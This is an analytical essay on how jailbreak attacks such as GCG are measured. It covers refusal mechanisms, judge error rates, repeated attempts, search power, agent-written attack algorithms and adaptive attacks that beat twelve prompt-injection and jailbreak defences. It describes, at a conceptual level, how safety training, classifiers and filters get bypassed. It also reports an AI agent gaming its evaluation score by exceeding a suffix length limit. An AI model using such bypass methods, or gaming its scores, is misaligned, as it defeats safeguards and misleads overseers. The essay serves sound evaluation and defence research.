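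Ordinary instructions make a better test. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) used multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge that Llama-3.1-8B usually refused to answer in open-ended form. Adding a plain instruction to answer with a single letter cut the probability of a refusal from about 0.5 to about 0.05. The instruction changed the form of the answer but left the question just as hazardous. The result is less alarming than it sounds, since a letter reveals much less than an explanation, but it is still hard to reconcile with a refusal that depends only on what the user wants to know. Geh and colleagues provide similar evidence, since they got past refusals by splitting the same text into different tokens.

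The second claim, that the model makes no lasting judgment, looks wrong. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) found that a simple classifier could still detect harmfulness from a model's activations after a prefilled opening had stopped the model from refusing. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker for the assistant's turn partway through harmful answers. The further the answer had gone, the more clearly the activations at that marker separated harmful from harmless text.

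There is similar evidence for suffixes. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) copied activations between adversarial and harmless prompts to locate the point where refusal forms, and found that point just after the key words of the request, well before the end of the input. According to its abstract, this earlier pattern often survives when GCG suppresses the final refusal signal. Arditi and colleagues also mention a separate 2023 paper by Zou and other co-authors, which found that suffixes barely changed a model's representation of harmfulness.

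So the models often do detect that a request is harmful, and the weak point is the link between detection and refusal. This conclusion is uncertain, because a classifier can find information in a model's activations that the model itself never uses. The ability to detect harm may also come from pre-training, since predicting text about crime probably requires some representation of what a crime is. In that case, safety training would mainly have linked refusal to a distinction the model had already learned.

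A working suffix may be better evidence about neural networks in general than about safety training. Optimized inputs also fool image classifiers, which are not trained to refuse anything, and GCG can make a chatbot repeat an exact string as well as comply with a request. Stronger evidence for shallow learning is where safety training changes the model's predictions and how little further training can alter the result.

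Deeper training is the most obvious way to disprove the inference. Qi and colleagues' training on 256 requests removed about 70% of GCG's success on its original test set, so at least some of the weakness comes from the choice of training examples and not from a limit on what models can learn. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess the request before it answers, so the training has its largest effect around the point where the model states its decision instead of on the first few words.

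If models like these kept refusing when attackers ran new searches against them, and when the same request came in unfamiliar wording, another language or a different answer format, it would be hard to maintain that they had learned only a reaction to phrasing. Resistance to suffixes alone would not be enough, because a model could learn to refuse whenever it sees gibberish and still answer the same question when asked to reply with a single letter.

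## What counts as a successful attack

Three papers report how often GCG gets past the refusals of Llama-2-7B-Chat when it searches for a separate suffix for each request. Zou and colleagues reported 56% in 2023. Chao and colleagues got 2% when they reran GCG for comparison with PAIR, and Eddoubi and colleagues got 40% in 2026. The model and the algorithm are the same each time, but the tests differ in other ways:

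| Reported rate | 56% | 2% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | First 100 in AdvBench | 100 in JailbreakBench | 100 random ones from AdvBench |
| System prompt | Default template | Llama-2's default safety instructions | Not given in the setup section |
| Judge | A "reasonable attempt" to comply, with human judgement where needed | Llama Guard, a classifier | GPT-4 |
| Budget | 500 steps of 512 candidates | 500 steps of 512 candidates | Not given in the setup section |

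AdvBench and JailbreakBench are published collections of harmful requests.

If GCG really broke the model 40% of the time, a test with 100 requests would almost never produce only two successes, so chance doesn't explain the 2%. The gap between 56% and 40% is about 2.3 standard errors, so chance could account for some of it but probably not all. The budget doesn't explain the gap between 56% and 2%, because it was the same in both tests.

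The judge explains part of that gap. When Chao and colleagues checked Llama Guard against human labels, it missed 47% of the successful jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 7% of the other answers. Those error rates would turn a true success rate of 56% into a measured rate of about 33%. The system prompt probably explains another part, since Llama-2's default instructions tell it not to give harmful or illegal answers. But Arditi and colleagues found that GCG still reached 34.5% with those instructions. Llama Guard's error rates would reduce that to 23%, still well above 2%.

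The rest is guesswork. The choice of requests is an obvious possible cause, because Chao and colleagues also ran GCG on 50 AdvBench requests and got a 54% success rate. However, they don't name the judge in the appendix with that result, and they list 5,120 queries per success instead of 256,000, so the requests may not be the only difference between the two tests.

### Phrases, classifiers, general models and people

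The simplest judge is a list of refusal phrases. If an answer contains none of them, it counts as a success. The list that Chao and colleagues took from the GCG work includes "I'm sorry", "illegal" and "unethical", and, less obviously, "self-care" and "awesome coffee". This rule takes almost no computation and always gives the same verdict on the same answer, but it ignores what the answer means. Suppose again that a model refuses to give pancake recipes. The rule would count an answer that repeats the word "pancake" forty times as a successful jailbreak, but would reject a complete recipe if it included a note that selling pancakes without a permit is illegal.

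Other judges evaluate the answer's content. Some, such as Llama Guard, are classifiers trained to recognize unsafe text. Others are general models with written instructions for judging answers. Chao and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate each answer from 1 to 10 and counted only a 10 as a jailbreak. Researchers usually check automatic judges against human judgments, but people are slow and don't always agree.

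Chao and colleagues compared six judges on 100 answers to AdvBench requests. Three experts labelled every answer, with 95% agreement, and their majority vote settled which ones were jailbreaks. A false positive is an unsuccessful answer that the judge counts as a jailbreak, and a false negative is a jailbreak that it misses:

| Judge | Agreement with experts | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
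| GPT-4 | 88% | 16% | 7% |
| Classifier from a 2023 attack competition | 81% | 11% | 30% |
| Refusal phrases | 80% | 23% | 16% |
| Llama Guard | 76% | 7% | 47% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 74% | 7% | 51% |
| Small BERT classifier | 66% | 4% | 74% |

Given the same instructions, GPT-4 missed 7% of the jailbreaks and GPT-4 Turbo missed 51%, so switching to the newer model as judge could cut a reported success rate almost in half. Chao and colleagues chose Llama Guard despite its many misses because they thought it more important not to count harmless answers as jailbreaks, and because anyone can download it and repeat the test.

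### How judge errors change the reported rate

The average effect of these errors follows from a formula that Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, apply to jailbreaks:

reported rate = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

Here a is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real jailbreaks that the judge recognizes, and FPR is its false positive rate. With refusal phrases, TPR is 0.84 and FPR is 0.23. If an attack really succeeds on 10% of requests, the reported rate is

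0.84 × 0.10 + 0.23 × 0.90 = 0.291

or about 29%. Around seven in ten of the reported successes would be false. The low true rate makes the problem worse, because there are nine failures for every success, and each failure is a chance for a false positive.

The 29% is uncertain. The error rates in the table imply that 57 of the 100 answers were not jailbreaks, so the 95% interval for the false positive rate is about 14% to 35%. Within that range, a true rate of 10% could be measured as 21% to 40%.

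Error rates from one test also may not hold in another. Chao and colleagues report success rates of 2% for GCG on Llama-2 and 0% for PAIR on Claude 2, although average scores could not fall much below 7% if Llama Guard's 7% false positive rate applied there. The false positive rate is probably lower in these cases because a model that refuses nearly everything in stock phrases gives the judge few opportunities to make a mistake.

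A judge's errors can distort comparisons between models, even when it is equally accurate on each. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. It misses more jailbreaks on one system and raises more false alarms on the other, so the reported rates are 46% and 60%. They also cite Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, who found that both of their judges often mistook a type of safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, which rarely happened with other models. Comparisons between attacks can be distorted in the same way, since a nonsense suffix may cause a model to write answers that a judge misclassifies.

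*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives the most pessimistic evidence about classifiers. It tested four of them on answers from four open-weight models under five methods, including GCG, PAIR and plain requests. People rated 6,642 answers from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or more counting as harmful. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the classifiers did only slightly better than chance. One of them agreed with people on just 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to plain requests. Neither changing the threshold for calling an answer harmful nor averaging the classifiers' scores fixed the problem.

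The human raters saw only answers that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, which removed most of the plain refusals that are easy to classify, so their ratings don't show that judges are wrong about half of all answers. The results are still worrying, because an attack's reported successes are all flagged answers. By the study's counts, the raters considered only 1,437 of the 6,642 answers harmful, or 22%, although the percentages printed beside the counts appear to be swapped.

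### A stricter judge on newer models

Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, ran GCG on three open-weight models and compared refusal phrases with GPT-4o, a general model that they asked to identify harmful answers. They used AdvBench and a set of requests for harmful code, and averaged ten runs for each result:

| Model | AdvBench, phrases | AdvBench, GPT-4o | Coding, phrases | Coding, GPT-4o |
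|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 93.3% | 62.6% | 92.7% | 66.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 68.7% | 39.9% | 80.6% | 63.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | – | 4.0% | – | 12.3% |

On AdvBench, GPT-4o's figures are about 30 percentage points lower for both small models. Phrase matching was useless for GPT-OSS-20B, the smaller of OpenAI's two downloadable models from 2025. The model's written reasoning rarely contains a stock refusal, so phrase matching would count nearly everything it writes as a successful attack.

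The choice of judge also changes the apparent ranking of models. For coding requests, phrase matching gives attack success rates of 80.6% on Llama-3.2-1B and 92.7% on Qwen2.5-0.5B, which makes Llama look clearly safer. The two models are nearly level when GPT-4o is the judge. The choice of judge can also make an attack appear to improve. When Tan and colleagues added randomness to GCG's choice of tokens, the success rate on Llama rose from 68.7% to 73.6% under phrase matching but did not change beyond the margin of error under GPT-4o.

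GPT-4o's lower figures are more believable than the phrase-based ones, but they may not be the true rates, given the large difference between GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. Tan and colleagues conclude that larger models resist GCG better, but this is hard to establish from three models from three different developers. Their searches also used 20,000 evaluations, less than a tenth of the original number, so the 4.0% for GPT-OSS-20B may partly reflect a weak attack.

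### Compliance without useful content

Much of the gap between lenient and strict judges comes from answers that sound compliant but contain little useful information. A model might write, "Sure, here is a pancake recipe. Pancakes are a matter of patience, and every cook finds their own way." This answer includes the whole target opening and no refusal phrase, but it gives no ingredients or steps.

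StrongREJECT, which Souly and colleagues published in 2024, addresses these "empty jailbreaks". Its automatic judge scores each answer from 0 to 1 instead of yes or no, so a vague reply can score lower than a detailed one. Wu and colleagues used it to evaluate GCG in their ECHO paper. On Llama-3.1-8B, they found that many suffixes still produced openings such as "Sure, here is", but the text that followed was evasive. GCG's average score was 0.303.

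An average score doesn't show how many attacks succeeded. Thirty complete recipes and seventy refusals would average 0.3, and so would a hundred vague answers that each scored 0.3. For GCG on this model, a separate yes-or-no classifier from the HarmBench benchmark also gave a success rate of 30%, which suggests that a minority of the answers were substantially harmful, rather than all of them slightly harmful.

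An answer can also be detailed but wrong. A pancake recipe that calls for a cup of salt instead of a cup of flour complies with the request but doesn't produce pancakes. The human raters for *A Coin Flip for Safety* would have counted a harmful answer with this kind of error as a success, because they were told to judge whether the model tried to comply, not whether its instructions would work. Zou and colleagues similarly counted a "reasonable attempt" as a success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* also cites earlier work that found the answers from many supposed jailbreaks to be made up or useless in practice.

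The right standard depends on the purpose of the test. Someone who wants to know whether safety training held should count the salty recipe as a successful attack, since the model complied with the request. But someone estimating how much a model would help a criminal needs to know whether the answer is correct, and none of the judges described here checks that reliably.

### More attempts, higher rates

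If an attack succeeds with probability p each time, and the attempts are independent, then the probability of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 1%, a single attempt nearly always fails, but 100 attempts succeed 63% of the time.

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to criticize a 2023 comparison on Llama-2-13B-Chat, which reported success rates of 89% for a method called Generation Exploitation and 31% for GCG. Generation Exploitation collected 392 answers to each request and submitted the one that a scoring model rated most harmful, while GCG submitted a single answer. A request with a 1% chance of success per answer would have a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 answers.

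They then tested how often repetition alone would succeed. They gave Llama-2-7B-Chat the 160 questions from Chu and colleagues' study of jailbreaks, with no attack added, and sampled 50 answers to each with the choice of tokens set to be very random. For 83% of the questions, at least one answer counted as a success. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in the original study had reached 88%, also with about 50 attempts. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that some elaborate attacks are barely more successful than asking the same question many times.

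Real attempts are often not independent. If an attack has a 20% chance of succeeding on every request each time, ten attempts will succeed on 89% of requests, but if it always works on a fifth of the requests and never on the rest, ten attempts will still succeed on only 20%. When Chouldechova and colleagues made the choice of tokens more random, the average success rate of a single answer stayed near 20% at most settings. The best-of-49 rate climbed because more requests had at least a small chance of success.

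In the 2023 transfer tests by Zou and colleagues, three of the strings tried on GPT-4 worked on 34.5%, 29.1% and 24.2% of requests. If the strings had succeeded independently, at least one of these three would have worked on about 65% of requests. The actual figure was 46.9%, even with a fourth string included. The strings must have tended to work on the same requests, so putting an average rate into the formula would have overstated the attack's success.

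Repeated attempts also make a false success more likely. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of a model's refusals, and the errors are independent, 50 attempts will produce at least one false success for 39% of requests that the model always refuses. This is a serious problem for Best-of-N, an attack that makes random changes to the characters of a request and may try up to 10,000 versions. *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrected the reported success rates by multiplying them by the share of flagged answers that people confirmed as harmful. In one comparison, Best-of-N fell from the highest rate of all the attacks to the lowest. The correction doesn't account for jailbreaks that the judge missed, so the corrected rates may be too low.

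Reporting the best of many attempts is reasonable, because a real attacker can also try again. But a fair comparison gives both attacks the same number of attempts, and a published success rate means little without that number.

### How much 40 or 100 requests can show

Most of the tests of GCG described so far used 100 requests or fewer. Even with a perfect judge, that leaves a wide range of possible true rates. These are 95% intervals by a standard method (Wilson's), assuming that the requests are independent:

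| Observed rate | 40 requests | 100 requests | 520 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0–9% | 0–4% | 0–1% |
| 10% | 4–23% | 6–17% | 8–13% |
| 50% | 35–65% | 40–60% | 46–54% |

Two attacks that succeed on 40% and 55% of 40 test requests could easily be equally good. Using the same requests for both attacks helps, because the comparison can then focus on the requests where the results differ.

The requests in a benchmark aren't fully independent, so the uncertainty about an attack's success rate on other requests is larger than a calculation that assumes independence would give. Chao and colleagues used only 50 AdvBench requests because the full set contains many duplicates. Results also vary between runs because the search is random. In Tan and colleagues' ten runs, the AdvBench success rates had standard deviations of 2 to 5 percentage points.

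Detecting rare failures requires much larger tests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that if the true rate of harmful answers is 1%, 299 independent requests are enough to keep the chance of seeing none below 5%. AdvBench, with 520 instructions, is large enough to meet this standard. But if the true rate is 0.1%, 520 requests would produce no harmful answers about 59% of the time. Kaur concludes that benchmarks of this size can provide useful evidence about common failures but very little about rare, catastrophic ones.

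### What the benchmarks fixed

AdvBench gave researchers a shared set of tests, made up of the strings and harmful requests that Zou and colleagues used to test GCG. A program can check whether a model's output matches a string exactly, but responses to the requests need a judge. AdvBench doesn't specify which judge to use, which is one reason why results on the same requests can differ so much.

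HarmBench, which Mazeika and colleagues released in 2024, standardized the judge as well. It includes 400 requests sorted by type of harm and a classifier built on Llama-2-13B. Wu and colleagues describe this classifier as the usual reference for comparing results between papers. JailbreakBench, also from 2024, has 100 requests, ten in each of ten categories, and a fixed set of instructions for Llama Guard. Those instructions define an answer as safe if it agrees to help and repeats the request but provides no actual content.

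An attack's success rate on a fixed list of requests is a useful measure of safety only if the requests are really harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined Chu and colleagues' 160 questions, which are supposed to break the usage policies of major AI companies. One asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten questions about political activities, they judged that answering one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline.

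In February 2025, Schwinn and colleagues argued that better benchmarks of this kind would not solve the underlying problem, which is that people disagree about what is harmful and developers train their models to follow different rules. HarmBench, for example, includes requests for copyrighted text, but some developers never tried to prevent their models from reproducing it, so those models can score badly for behaving as their developers intended. Many studies also use a company's model as the judge, and the company may change it at any time.

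Schwinn and colleagues also point out that text attacks, unlike image attacks, have no natural limit within which to measure robustness. Image researchers could check their tests by removing the limit. An attack with unlimited freedom should always succeed, so if it failed, something was wrong with the test. Automated text attacks are too weak for that check to work.

They propose studying simpler problems with definite answers. One option is to test whether an attack can make a model use slurs, which are much easier to detect than harm in general. Another is to train a model to hide a key unless the input contains a secret trigger, and see whether a search can extract it. The exact-string half of AdvBench already works somewhat like this. For comparing search algorithms, the proposal seems clearly right, because it removes the judge and its errors.

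Testing whether a model guards a key is less convincing as a way to measure safety. Schwinn and colleagues discuss the main objection themselves, which is that a model could guard its key perfectly and still comply with a reworded harmful request. Rewriting such a request in the past tense was enough to jailbreak most leading models at the time. People found this by experimenting with real requests, not through automatic attacks.

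Two newer proposals keep realistic requests and try to measure success on them more accurately. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that researchers define success before testing, compare only rates that count attempts in the same way, and report the judge's error rates separately for each model and attack. *A Coin Flip for Safety* introduces ReliableBench, 41 HarmBench requests whose answers are easier to judge, and JudgeStressTest, a set of 971 difficult answers for testing judges. On a balanced set of answers to the 41 requests, the judges' average accuracy rises to only 70%. Neither proposal has become a common standard. Wu and colleagues' 2026 experiments still use requests from AdvBench and HarmBench and judges from StrongREJECT and HarmBench.

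## What a low success rate shows

Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse requests for pancake recipes, and a tester runs GCG on 100 such requests. The search finds a working suffix for four of them. If the judge was right about the answers, those four suffixes prove that the model has a weakness. The 96 failures are harder to interpret, because there may be no input that works on those requests, or there may be many that GCG missed.

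### A bound from one side

Schwinn and colleagues describe the problem in terms of bounds. What matters is the model's worst behaviour over all the inputs that an attacker may use. An attack gives a lower bound on how bad that behaviour is, and a mathematical proof, called a certificate, gives an upper bound. For refusals, let V be the share of test requests for which at least one allowed input draws a harmful answer. If attacks find such an input for a share a of the requests, and a certificate rules one out for a share c, then

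a ≤ V ≤ 1 − c

In the pancake test, a is 0.04 and c is 0 because there is no certificate, so V could be anything from 4% to 100%. If GCG had failed every time, V could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the test would not have narrowed the range.

Lower bounds from different attacks can be combined. If a random search breaks 50 of the 100 requests, including three of the four that GCG broke, then 51 requests have a known attack and V is at least 51%. When a tester has run several attacks, the number to report is therefore the share of requests that at least one of them broke, not their average success rate.

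A judge's false positives can break the inequality by pushing a above V. The bound covers only the requests in the test, so a claim about other requests also needs a margin of error. V depends on which inputs the tester allows and on how the model picks its tokens. A model that picks at random gives every answer some probability, so the tester has to decide how often an input must work to count as a success.

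A failed search can still be informative if the tester knows how good the search is. Suppose it finds a working input for a share d of the requests that have one. Then

a = d × V

and d can be called the power of the search. If the power is 0.9, a success rate of 4% means that V is about 4.4%, which is reassuring. If the power is 0.05, the same 4% means that V is 80%. Papers on jailbreaks nearly always report a, and hardly ever d.

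### How much the searches miss

One way to measure the power of a search is to run it on problems known to have a solution. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues did this in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023), shortly before GCG appeared. They first used two older methods, GBDA and a token search called ARCA, to try to make chatbots produce short toxic phrases. With up to 30 tokens added after the question, ARCA succeeded 84% of the time on GPT-2, 61% on a LLaMA chatbot without safety training, and 8% on Vicuna, which had some. The low rate on Vicuna could mean that safety training is a good defence or that the attack was weak. Carlini and colleagues then tested the attacks on cases where brute force had shown that a working input existed, and the attacks still failed to find it. They concluded that the attacks were too weak to tell a robust model from a fragile one. Later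 that year, GCG reached 99% on Vicuna-7B, although on a different task.

A stronger attack can also reveal the power of a weaker one. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2024) tests five attacks on ten open-weight models, with the same 300 requests, system prompt and judge throughout. On Llama-3.1-8B, GCG succeeded on 10% of requests. The random search by Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, which adds a suffix to a hand-written template, succeeded on 97%. V is therefore at least 97%, and GCG's power on this model was about 10%.

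There is no standard correction for this, because power varies so much between models. GCG's power was at least 70% on Vicuna-13B and about 1% on Llama-3.2-1B. Llama-3.2-1B ranked as the most robust of the ten models under GCG, but as one of the weaker ones under the random search, which had a 95% success rate on it. Gemma-7B ranked as the most robust under the random search, with a 46% success rate. Much of the gap between the two attacks may come from the template rather than a better search. This matters for judging the search algorithms, but it doesn't affect the bound, since any user can type a template.

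GCG had a 4.0% success rate on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. *Mind the Gap* (2025) tested the same model with an attack similar to PAIR, allowing up to four rounds per request. That attack succeeded on 15 of 38 requests, or 39%. The two tests used different requests and judges, so the ratio of the two rates doesn't measure how strong GCG is. Still, the 4.0% is clearly a poor basis for calling the model robust.

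Running the attack on the undefended model first is a simple precaution. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) removed some of the parameters of three open-weight models to make them less harmful, and planned to test the results with a universal GCG suffix. On the original Qwen2.5-14B and 32B, the suffix drew compliant answers about Marvel characters and fitness tips, with average harmfulness scores below 0.05 out of 1. The researchers therefore did not run the attack on the altered versions, where a low score would not have shown that removing parameters had any effect. The attack worked better on the original Llama-3.1-8B, scoring 0.281, so the comparison with the altered version, which scored 0.002, was informative.

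*Sockpuppetting* (2026) also reports that GCG did little better than the plain requests on Gemma and Llama 3.1. It gives three possible reasons: its version of GCG stops early when progress stalls, the search is random, and newer models may have been trained against well-known attacks. The paper cautions that its comparisons are relative to its own GCG runs and are not evidence of the best that GCG can do.

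### Position, breadth and other easy gains

GCG does not seem to be close to the best possible search, since a small change can raise its success rate considerably. On Qwen2.5-7B, Eddoubi and colleagues raised the rate from 45% to 60% just by running the search with the tokens before the request instead of after it. Trying each finished string in both positions added only one point to each rate, bringing them to 46% for strings optimized as suffixes and 61% for those optimized as prefixes.

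No position was best on every model. On Mistral-7B, suffixes succeeded on 94% of requests, and prefixes on 80% even when tried in both positions. On Vicuna-7B, trying both positions raised the success rate for prefixes from 83% to 99%. The gain was larger for transfer, where suffixes from Llama-2 worked on Vicuna 24% of the time in their original position and 73% of the time if success in either position counted. Some of these gains come from having two attempts, and with 100 requests the difference between 45% and 60% is only about two standard errors. But an attacker can easily make two attempts, so a test that fixes the position understates the risk on some models. *SlotGCG* (2026) also treats token position as a weakness that attacks can exploit.

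Other parts of the standard search also look weak. When Hofer and colleagues replaced GCG's gradient with a random choice of tokens, the attack did about as well on a Qwen model, and sometimes better. Nurlanov and colleagues found much the same with RAILS. In *Breadth Beats Depth*, Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue that GCG and its successors follow a single line of search too far, and that averaging the loss over many requests favours the easy ones. Their method runs several short searches and continues only the promising ones. It raised the success rates of several GCG variants and took less time.

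### Attack algorithms written by AI agents

*Claudini* (2026) tested how much better token search could get if AI agents did the research. The agents wrote programs that search for attack strings, rather than writing the strings themselves. Each agent started with the code and results of 33 published methods and a script that scored any new method under a fixed computing budget. In each round it read the earlier results, wrote a new version, ran it and examined the outcome. A run lasted about 100 rounds. The main agent was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

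In one experiment, the agents developed attack algorithms on a harmless task, making three small open-weight models produce random sequences of ten tokens. The researchers then used these algorithms against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a version of Llama 3.3 specially trained to resist prompt injection. The attack had to make the model output a fixed, harmless word instead of following the user's instruction. On 50 new instructions, the best earlier method succeeded 82% of the time, even after automatic tuning. The agents' best methods succeeded every time with the same computing budget, which showed that the 82% underestimated how often the attack could succeed. Forcing one word is much easier than making an assistant carry out a harmful task, so the 100% is better evidence of how well the search works than of what an attacker could do with the model.

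A second experiment targeted GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that decides whether a message breaks a written safety policy. The attack had to make the model classify dangerous queries about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons as safe. The best published method, I-GCG, succeeded on 47.5% of 40 new queries, and two independent agent runs reached 75% and 80%. The agent runs' figures are for whichever version in each run scored highest on the test queries, which inflates them somewhat, but the gap is probably too large for selection alone to explain.

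The agents made most of their progress by combining parts of published methods and adjusting the settings. Their few new ideas mostly helped a search get out of dead ends. They also depended heavily on the library of 33 methods. With the full library, Opus 4.6 brought the loss on the practice targets down to 0.12. Starting with only GCG, it got no lower than 2.12, although it had internet access and found another published method. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 1.06 with the full library and 6.03 starting with only GCG.

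For a fair comparison, the researchers also tuned 25 of the older methods with Optuna, a program that searches for good settings, giving each method 100 trials. The tuned methods overfitted, as their loss on the practice targets kept falling after their loss on new targets stopped improving. The best of them ended with a loss of 1.70 on practice targets and 2.45 on new ones, compared with 0.12 and 0.26 for the best method by Opus 4.6. Claude also overfitted late in one run, when it began to game the score, for example by lengthening the suffix beyond the limit and by trying many random seeds. This lowered the practice loss but did not help on new targets.

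*Claudini* proposes that any new defence should have to survive this kind of automated research before anyone believes it is robust. That seems reasonable, but only as a minimum, because the agents improved only white-box token searches. A defence that stops every such search could still fail against a well-written role-play.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

An adaptive attack is designed or tuned for a particular defence. Many papers on defences instead test against a fixed list of known jailbreaks. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) points out that these prompts never change in response to the defence, whereas an attacker who sees the responses can learn where the defence fails.

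In early 2025, Schwinn and colleagues doubted that many researchers would try to break published defences for language models, because the attacks needed so much labour and computation. That October, Nasr and colleagues broke twelve such defences, ten designed to stop prompt injection and two to stop jailbreaks. The original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

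A few defenses were partial exceptions. PIGuard, a classifier that screens inputs, held the attack success rate to 71%. MELON, which runs the model twice to look for suspicious actions, held it to 76% when the attack had no information about MELON's design, but the rate was 95% when it did. Against Data Sentinel, which checks inputs with a hidden test, attacks got the model to do the attacker's task instead of the user's with just over 80% accuracy.

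Seven of the defences went through the same test, a set of tasks in which an AI agent uses tools such as email. An automated search, in which a language model wrote and revised the attack text, had up to 800 queries per task. These are the results with two underlying models from 2025, next to those of a fixed attack prompt:

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, search |
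|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed prompt never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, while the search broke the undefended model on 75% of tasks. A developer who used only the fixed prompt could have credited any of the seven defences with perfect protection.

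The table also shows that the 90% figure depends on the underlying model. With GPT-5 Mini, no defence had an attack success rate above 81%, and Spotlighting, which marks the text the model should trust, cut the rate from 75% to 47%. The rates for Protect AI exclude some tasks that the defence made impossible, which may be why its 81% is higher than the rate with no defence. Nasr and colleagues believe that attacks with a larger budget would also break GPT-5 Mini most of the time, but they did not test this.

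"The Attacker Moves Second" recommends attacks that work with whole pieces of text over gradient searches, which it describes as unreliable. Its own results provide little evidence on this point, because they include a gradient search, a version of GCG, against only one of the twelve defences. That search succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 98% for an attack based on reinforcement learning. The recommendation seems to rest on the wider record of gradient searches.

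### Filters for improbable text

GCG suffixes usually look like gibberish, so an obvious defence is to block improbable text. Such a filter stopped nearly all of Chao and colleagues' GCG attacks on Vicuna, but those attacks weren't designed to avoid it.

Boreiko and colleagues turned the filter into a rule that every attack must obey. This gives text attacks a limit like the one on image attacks. They counted how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs in a trillion tokens of ordinary text and code. The probability that token w follows token u is then roughly

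P(w | u) = count(u, w) / count(u)

with one added to the count of every pair, so that pairs missing from the corpus don't get a probability of zero. The perplexity of a stretch of eight tokens, which contains seven pairs, is

(1/P₁ × 1/P₂ × … × 1/P₇)^(1/7)

If every pair has a probability of 1 in 100, the perplexity is 100. An attack breaks the rule if any eight tokens in a row have a perplexity above 38,276, a threshold that 99.9% of ordinary text stays below. One unlikely pair isn't enough to break the rule. If six pairs have a probability of 1 in 100 and one has a probability of 1 in 10 million, the perplexity is only about 520.

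This measure has some advantages over the usual one, which comes from a neural language model. It is the same for every target, anyone can look up which pairs made a string improbable, and checking a string takes almost no computation. With the rule in place, strings from ordinary GCG and random search almost never got through. Boreiko and colleagues then adapted each attack to look only for strings that obey the rule. These are the average success rates over the ten models:

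| Attack | No limit | Adapted to the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Random search with template | 89% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | 22% | 19% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% |

A filter that looked almost perfect against the original token searches thus made only a small difference once the searches were adapted to it. Boreiko and colleagues conclude that token searches beat attacks designed to be readable, even when both must stay readable. The random search results support this, although the template accounts for part of that method's success, and GCG's lead over AutoDAN is small.

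Some of the detailed results can only reflect chance or the quality of the search. On Llama-3.2-1B, for example, PAIR's success rate rose from 2% to 5% under the limit. The limit only removes possible attacks, so it can't make a model more vulnerable, and the search without it must have missed attacks that would have worked.

A stricter threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more ordinary text. When Boreiko and colleagues set it so that 95% of normal text passed, it was hard to get a success rate above 25% with the random search on Llama-2-7B. Because the token counts come mostly from English, even the lenient threshold rejected 29% of the test requests in German and 69% in Finnish, compared with 0.3% in English.

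They also tried the more common filter, which uses the target model's own perplexity. On the first 50 requests, the adapted random search succeeded 62% of the time on Llama-2-7B with either filter, but it needed about 4.5 times as much computation against the model-based one. If they had allowed less computation, the model-based filter would have looked safer than it was.

### Changing the input before the model reads it

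A suffix found by search often depends on its exact tokens, so another group of defences alters the input before the model sees it. SmoothLLM makes random changes to copies of the prompt and bases its output on how the model responds to most of them. Other systems have a language model paraphrase the prompt. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026), paraphrasing cut the success rate on Llama-3.1-8B from 45% to 5%. On Mistral-7B, the rate was 50% without paraphrasing and 60% with it. The paper calls the Mistral figures provisional because they come from a simple rule-based judge, but they are a good reason not to assume that a defence effective on one model will work on another.

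Randomly changing or paraphrasing a prompt does little to stop an attack that works through its meaning, such as a nervous cook's plea for a recipe, because the meaning survives both. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) makes this general criticism of defences that look for unnatural text.

Erase-and-check is unusual in offering a certificate. It deletes tokens from the prompt in many ways and rejects the prompt if a safety filter flags any of the remainders as harmful. If an attacker adds a suffix to "Give me a pancake recipe", and the suffix is no longer than the length that the method erases, one of the remainders is the plain request. So if the filter flags the plain request, the method rejects the prompt whatever the suffix is. If the filter flags 90% of plain requests, then c is 0.9 and V is at most 10%. But this V covers only attacks that add tokens to a plain request, so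 the certificate doesn't apply to role-plays or rewordings.

### Training on attacks

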